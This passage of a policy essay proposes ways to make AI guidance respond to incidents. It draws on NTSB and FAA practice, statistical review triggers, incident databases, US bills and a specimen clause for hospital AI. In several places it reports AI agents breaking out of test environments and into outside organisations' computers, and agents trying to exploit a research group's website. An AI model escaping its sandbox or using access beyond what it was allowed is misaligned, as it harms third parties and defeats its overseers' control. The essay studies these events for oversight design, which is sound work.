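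Press attention does not always rise and fall with danger. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer, according to research summarised in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). With AI, reporters may also lose interest in failures that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes both effects in the AIID and suggests that underreporting outweighs the extra attention.

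### Exposure, definitions and causes

As with crashes and miles driven, a count of incidents says little about risk without a figure for use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
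| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew by two thirds. For someone writing guidance, the first change suggests that better safeguards help, and the second that more people may need protection. But the figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's published data to all chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may behave quite differently. After allowing for such uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had not. They gave a 10% probability that harm per conversation had grown, and 32% that the data didn't support any firm classification.

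Definitions of an AI incident differ between databases and change over time. On 5 May 2024, the AIID had 657 incidents and another public repository, AIAAIC, had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC also accepts controversies, and the two record different details about each case. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, so a trend that spans that date mixes two ways of counting. Its current method can include events whose link to AI is disputed. When Microsoft's Copilot, Outlook and Teams failed for over 12 hours in November 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded an AI incident, though Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage.

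Drafters most need to know what caused an incident, but causes are the hardest thing to learn from public reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that incident databases mostly hold high-level information, enough to sort incidents into broad types. The study of incidents involving children recorded only one main failure for each case, although several may have combined. Sometimes even the product is unknown. When agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Epoch did not name the models in its public account because it had not verified which ones were involved.

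The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash was detailed enough to support specific advice, such as putting a second operator in the vehicle. A database entry recording only that a test vehicle had killed a pedestrian would have supported little more than a call for more care.

### A trigger that counts reports

An agency could set a trigger, which is a commitment to review its guidance when a stated event or number of events occurs. For example, a health agency that normally receives two reports a quarter of serious harm involving AI in hospitals could promise a review after any quarter with six or more.

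If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per quarter, the probability of exactly *k* incidents in a quarter is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*! (the Poisson formula). With λ = 2, the probability of five or fewer incidents is 98.3%. If six or more incidents trigger a review, chance alone will therefore trigger one in about 1.7% of quarters, or once every 15 years on average.

That sounds well designed, but the trigger is poor at noticing real change:

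| What happens | True serious incidents per quarter | Reports per quarter, on average | Chance of a review each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 2 | 1.7% |
| The danger doubles | 4 | 4 | 21% |
| The danger doubles, then half of incidents go unreported | 4 | 2 | 1.7% |
| The danger stays the same, but a looser definition doubles the reports | 2 | 4 | 21% |

When the true rate doubles, the agency has a 38% chance of going a whole year without a review. If hospitals then stop reporting half of their incidents, the counts will show no increase. This could easily happen, since a hospital that expects reports to bring new demands has a reason to report less.

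If the agency lowered the threshold to four reports, it would notice a doubling in 57% of quarters, but it would also hold a review in 14% of quarters when nothing had changed, about once every 21 months. No threshold avoids this trade-off when there are so few reports.

The formula also makes the trigger look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that incidents are independent. One faulty update can hurt patients in several hospitals at once. If incidents always came in pairs but still averaged two incidents a quarter, the false alarm rate would rise from 1.7% to 8%.

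### Single grave events

Some events justify a review regardless of how often they happen. Pennsylvania asked developers about inattentive operators after one death. A severity trigger for AI could work the same way, with a review whenever a model breaks out of a test and enters another organisation's computers.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting rules to depend on how much an event would change what officials or the public understand about risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, because it revealed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or because a safeguard failed. This test would cover the Hugging Face attack before anyone was hurt. But it leaves companies more room for judgement, so one that did not want to report an event could call it unsurprising. An agency could combine the test with a short list of specific events, which would be harder to evade but would miss anything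 its drafters had not imagined.

Severity triggers also depend on detailed reports, since the agency has only one case to learn from. Under New York's law, a report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Those items would not show how hard the sealed environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, or how long they went unnoticed. New York's financial regulator might ask for more detail, since it has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

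### Larger numbers

Pooling reports makes it easier to detect a change in a common type of harm. Suppose four agencies each normally receive two reports a quarter about different hospitals, for a total of eight. If they set a joint trigger at 15 reports, the false alarm rate stays at 1.7%, but the chance of noticing a doubling within the quarter rises from 21% for one agency alone to 63%.

Pooling reports from several agencies works only if the agencies use the same definition and receive reports of different incidents. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, but they regulate many of the same developers, so all three could receive a report of the same escaped model. An agency that pooled those reports without checking would count one incident three times, repeating the OECD monitor's problem with duplicates.

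Near misses provide even larger counts. If hospitals recorded 50 a quarter, such as wrong doses that a nurse caught in time, a trigger at 66 would give a false alarm in under 2% of quarters and would almost never miss a doubling. Recording near misses also helps to distinguish how often the software fails from how often the people meant to catch a failure miss it, which a count of injuries combines. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses for this reason, and notes that medical AI has nothing as standardised as aviation's confidential reporting system.

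Aviation studies summarised in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents, and that pilots in Greece withheld reports because they feared blame and damage to their careers. A rise in near-miss reports may therefore occur because a recent accident has made staff more willing to report, even if the danger has not changed. Confidentiality should reduce the fear, but it also makes the data harder for outsiders to check.

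Exposure figures, which show how much a product is used, would help interpret all of these counts. If use of the hospital software triples while incidents double, the risk per use has fallen by a third, though a trigger based on incident counts may still go off. Companies usually know how often customers use a product, and reporting that figure takes much less work than investigating an incident.

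One company, Anthropic, has published something close to an incident rate. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. That is about one in 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, and the review may have missed some incidents. Even so, this wide range is more useful to an agency than three news stories would be.

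### Harms that have not happened

Incident counts are almost useless for judging catastrophic risk until a catastrophe has happened. Suppose five years pass without an AI system helping anyone cause mass deaths. If the true rate were one such disaster every 20 months, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in those five years. We can therefore rule out higher rates with reasonable confidence, but we can't distinguish a much lower rate from zero, and that lower rate would still be intolerable. The record also describes older models, which may have lacked the abilities that make new ones dangerous.

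Evidence about these risks has to come largely from tests, in which developers or outside evaluators check whether a model can help design a weapon, evade monitoring or break into a protected network. They can run a test thousands of times before release and count the attempts, so they have the exposure figure that incident databases lack. They can also change one safeguard at a time to see what difference it makes, which gives better evidence about causes than most incident reports do.

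Tests have limits too. OpenAI had switched off some of its released products' safeguards for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the result shows what the models could do without them and is weaker evidence about ordinary customers' use. A test also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. OpenAI meant to measure hacking ability in an environment it believed was sealed, and learned otherwise only because the agents got out.

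## Ways to tie guidance to incidents rather than elections

In US aviation, one agency investigates accidents, another regulates, and a statute requires the regulator to respond publicly to the investigator. The statute doesn't require anyone to change a policy, but it makes accidents harder for officials to ignore. The United States has nothing comparable for AI, though bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would copy parts of the aviation system.

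### From accident to rule

The NTSB started in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, Congress separated the board from the department in 1974 and also authorised it to evaluate the government's own transport safety agencies. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

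An air accident can lead to new advice or rules in five steps:

1. NTSB investigators examine the site, the flight logs and the maintenance records, and interview staff. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.
2. The board decides on a probable cause and issues recommendations. It can issue urgent ones before the investigation ends.
3. The regulator replies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the transportation secretary has 90 days to state whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The department must give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. For urgent recommendations, the board asks for a reply within 30 days (NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*).
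4. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database and rates the reply. It follows each recommendation until it can close it, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.
5. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, chooses an instrument. An advisory circular is non-binding guidance, often describing one acceptable way to meet a regulation. An airworthiness directive legally obliges owners to inspect or repair a type of aircraft. The FAA can also write a new regulation.

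The FAA can act before the NTSB finishes an investigation. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency order grounding similar aircraft for inspection. The NTSB finished its investigation in June 2025 and found that a manufacturing error had left the plane without four bolts when the airline received it (NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*).

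Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

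Such records help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA partly for failing to review its data and to act on recommendations to move helicopter traffic away from the airport.

### How often the regulator agrees

The NTSB has issued more than 15,600 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable. The FAA says it agrees with the NTSB about 80% of the time, according to Pimentel, an aviation journalist.

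In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the acceptance rate stays between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, a period with two changes of party in the White House. The figures appear to be cumulative, which would hide a bad year, so the steady rate may not show that elections don't matter. Suppose the board had closed 10,000 recommendations, 82% of them as acceptable, and the next year only 60% of 300 closures were acceptable. The cumulative rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

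A high acceptance rate can also hide long delays. The board made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The FAA told The Air Current, a trade publication, that it had fully addressed seven of those it received and would finish more than half by the end of 2027. In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

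One long-running dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Under a 2010 rule, aircraft in much controlled airspace have had to broadcast their positions since January 2020, but they don't have to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. Homendy said the equipment could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision, and asked how many more decades the board would have to recommend it. An opponent of a blanket mandate, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB*, cited technological barriers and warned against limiting aviation to one technology. The head of the FAA said in July that the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress, where the two chambers had passed rival bills.

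A refusal can also be sensible, and a duty to explain still allows one. For years the NTSB wanted children under two to have their own seats on planes. In 2005 the FAA declined to require this, reasoning that some families would drive to avoid buying another ticket, and that driving is more dangerous.

The 90-day duty also covers NHTSA, because it is part of the Department of Transportation. NHTSA met the deadline after Tempe, replying in 86 days, but the law did not require it to set a date for the reconsideration it promised. The department must also report to Congress each year on unfinished and refused recommendations, but only those about airlines.

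### Options for AI guidance

Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define adaptive regulation as a process in which an agency collects data, learns from it and adjusts its policy over time. In planned adaptive regulation, the agency plans these steps from the start. London and Danks proposed that regulators approve automated vehicles in stages and monitor them, much as the FDA does with medical products. NHTSA's newer exemptions, which the agency can widen or tighten later, resemble this approach.

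Agencies could apply the idea to AI guidance in several ways:

| Option | Existing example or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Yearly review of rules in the FRONTIER Act | A review can be a formality |
| Triggers | The specimen clause below | They miss harm that nobody reports |
| Published reasons and evidence | The 90-day reply to the NTSB | Officials can find reasons afterwards |
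| Separate technical and policy texts | NIST's online list of standards for its Cybersecurity Framework | Some advice is both |
| Independent drafting body | No close US example | Voters can't remove the drafters |
| Statutory protection | NIST's duty to define fairness and bias | Mistakes are hard to correct |

In the invented example about delivery robots, a new government withdrew a whole document, including its braking advice, because it disliked a different change. The braking advice would have survived if it had been published separately. But an agency could not expect to end the dispute over testing for bias by putting that advice in a technical annex.

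The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, concerns binding rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, but agencies could use its methods for guidance. Every two years, an official would decide whether to raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, and publish the reasons. The official could not lower the thresholds, so if smaller models became as dangerous as the largest ones are now, Congress would have to act, whatever the incident reports showed. Large developers would have 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change to their safety frameworks. No general statute requires federal agencies to do the same when they change guidance.

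The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST. The board would write best practices and "periodically reassess" them, but the bill sets no date or trigger for reassessment, so the board could leave them unchanged for nine years, as NHTSA did with ADS 2.0. The bill's incident database is more promising because NIST would give all reports of one incident a single identifier and record its cause, which would address two weaknesses of existing databases. Reporting would be voluntary, as in the hub proposed by the Federation of American Scientists.

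Other proposals would add a body to investigate incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argues that a safety board could find the root causes of significant AI incidents and help officials write better policy. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would go further than the NTSB model by requiring AI companies to make the changes the investigating agency recommended. One of its precedents is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, after which the US nuclear regulator started a research programme and, in 1980, issued new fire safety rules. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

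An AI board would need records like those from a flight recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. The board would also need the findings of companies' own investigations. EU law requires companies to investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report the results.

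The board probably could not investigate every AI incident, because there would be too many. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident, but Paul Rosenzweig argued in 2018 that a computer security board would need a threshold for choosing cases, according to the R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?*.

### A specimen clause

This clause combines a trigger, a deadline and a duty to explain. It is written for an agency that publishes guidance on AI in hospitals and receives reports of harm.

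A rule could require the agency to review its guidance when it receives a credible report that a covered AI system may have contributed to a death, when it receives 15 or more reports of serious harm in one quarter, or when two years have passed since its last review. Within 14 days of any of these events, the agency would have to publish a notice stating what started the review. Within 90 days of the event, it would have to publish its decision to revise the guidance or leave it unchanged, with the incidents and research it considered, including evidence against its conclusion. If it left the guidance unchanged, it would also have to give its reasons and name a date within 12 months on which it would reconsider. The agency could combine reviews of the same problem and issue interim advice at any time. Whenever it added, changed or deleted a passage, it would have to state whether its main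 reason was evidence, law or policy, and publish the evidence. This last requirement would apply to every revision or withdrawal, whatever prompted it.

The time limit runs from a report because waiting for an investigator's findings could take too long. The NTSB needed a year to explain the Washington collision and 20 months for Tempe. Paragraph 4 prevents an agency from postponing its reconsideration indefinitely, as NHTSA was able to do. Paragraph 5 matters most after an election, because a new government would have to explain each deletion.

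The clause would have little force in the guidance, which the agency can rewrite at will. If Congress put the clause in a statute, a court could order an agency that missed its deadline to publish a decision, but could not use the clause to dictate what the agency decided.

### An invented death

Suppose a hospital uses software that summarises patients' records for emergency doctors. On 4 November 2028, three days before a presidential election, the hospital reports that a patient has died after an injection of penicillin. The patient's allergy was recorded only in a scanned letter, and the summary left it out.

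The agency publishes its notice on 18 November. Its staff ask other hospitals about scanned letters and hear of two similar omissions that nurses caught in time. In December the agency issues interim advice to test the software on scanned documents and to warn the doctor whenever it can't read part of a record.

A president from the other party takes office on 20 January. The new officials want fewer demands on software companies, and they have until 2 February to publish a decision. If they drop the interim advice, they must print their reasons next to one death and two near misses, so they keep it. They also delete an older request for yearly public reports on errors, and give "policy" as the reason. Four years later, another government can restore the request without changing the advice on scanned letters.

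Worse, the new officials might cite a supplier's survey and label the deletion "evidence". The clause would not stop them, but they would have to publish the survey, so anyone could check whether it supported the change.

### Objections

*Presidential Administration* (2001), which Elena Kagan wrote as a law professor before she joined the Supreme Court, defends presidents who direct what agencies do. Voters choose the president and know whom to blame, whereas few could name the officials who write guidance. A president can also push a slow bureaucracy to act. On this view, a new government that rewrites guidance is doing its job, and a procedure that slows the rewriting protects the choices of the side that lost the election.

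This is a good argument against independent drafting bodies and against fixing particular wording in a statute. An independent drafter who decided how much risk to accept would be making a political choice without answering to voters. The argument is much weaker against a duty to explain. Kagan's case depends partly on the public being able to see who is responsible for a decision, which is easier when an agency labels a change "policy." Political attention can also speed up learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) linked the department's progress on the board's recommendations to LaHood's decision to make safety the top priority.

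If incident reports trigger changes to guidance, companies have a reason to report less. Aviation addresses this by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis for the same separation under the EU AI Act, and warns that without it, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A framework for Utah, described by StateScoop, takes the opposite approach by asking companies in the state's AI testing programme to pledge to publish their findings.

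Employees and users can report what a company leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel open to the public, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Act would not protect employees from being fired for using the channel. Some under-reporting would remain, so the specimen clause includes a review every two years even if no reports arrive.

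Frequent revision costs companies money, especially where a state law refers to the latest version of a federal text. A hospital supplier might finish adapting to one edition just as the next comes out. But a review doesn't have to lead to a revision, and an agency can give companies time to adjust. The FRONTIER Act would allow at least 180 days before a new threshold took effect. An agency should publish a warning about a lethal fault at once, but it can leave changes to terminology until the two-year review.

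Companies that lose influence over a president may try to influence an insulated board instead. They have less reason to do this with the NTSB because it writes no rules and approves no products. Warner's AI Risk Board would write best practices, and some of its members would come from AI developers. The bill would make them disclose their interests and bar them from votes that would directly benefit their employers. Those rules are sensible, but the board would still need experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Even the NTSB had only 416 employees in late 2025, although Congress had told it to have 445.

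Finally, a later government can repeal almost any procedure. The Department of Transportation adopted, scrapped and restored its rules on guidance in less than seven years. SC Magazine's *Cyberattacks are not plane crashes* describes the cyber review board, modelled on the NTSB, that Joe Biden ordered in 2021. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. By contrast, the duty to answer the NTSB has survived under nine presidents since Congress enacted it in January 1975, and Congress strengthened it in 2010 and 2024. However, a statute protects the procedure better than it protects the people who run it. Donald Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025, before the vice chairman's term ended.

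It therefore makes more sense for Congress to protect the duty to review and explain than to protect the guidance itself. Either party can use this duty against the other, so each has some reason to keep it.

### The vehicle and FDA cases

These judgements are necessarily speculative:

| Case | Most relevant option | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA drops its Level 2 advice, 2017 | Reasons for each change | The same cut, with a public explanation |
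| NHTSA leaves ADS 2.0 unchanged after Tempe | Separate technical text; date for reconsideration | Possibly advice on supervising test operators |
| NHTSA leaves ADS 2.0 unchanged after the Cruise crash | Trigger and deadline | New advice on what to do after a crash |
| FDA keeps its 2005 guidance on software applications until 2023 | Fixed review dates | An earlier update, perhaps soon after the pump data |
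| FDA revises its decision-support guidance, 2022 and 2026 | Clearer statute; published evidence | Less legal dispute, but a similar political choice |
| FDA reverses its position on wristbands, 2026 | Reasons for each change | The same reversal, labelled as policy |

A trigger would probably have made the most difference after the Cruise crash. The pedestrian survived, so a vehicle version of the clause would have to cover serious injuries as well as deaths. NHTSA would then have had to give the public a decision by the end of December 2023. Advice to check under the car first would have imposed little burden, and neither party had a reason to oppose it.

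The options would have had less effect in 2017, because the new administration wanted to reduce demands on carmakers and had the authority to do so. They would have required the administration to explain publicly why it was dropping the advice that best matched the Williston crash, which might have embarrassed it into keeping a sentence or two.

Incident triggers would have been nearly useless for decision-support software, since developers of exempt products don't have to report harm. A fixed review with a duty to publish evidence would have worked better. In 2022 the FDA would have had to look beyond one paper from 2004 and discuss the independent test of Epic's sepsis model. In 2026 it would have had to explain why it was deleting its warning about single recommendations.
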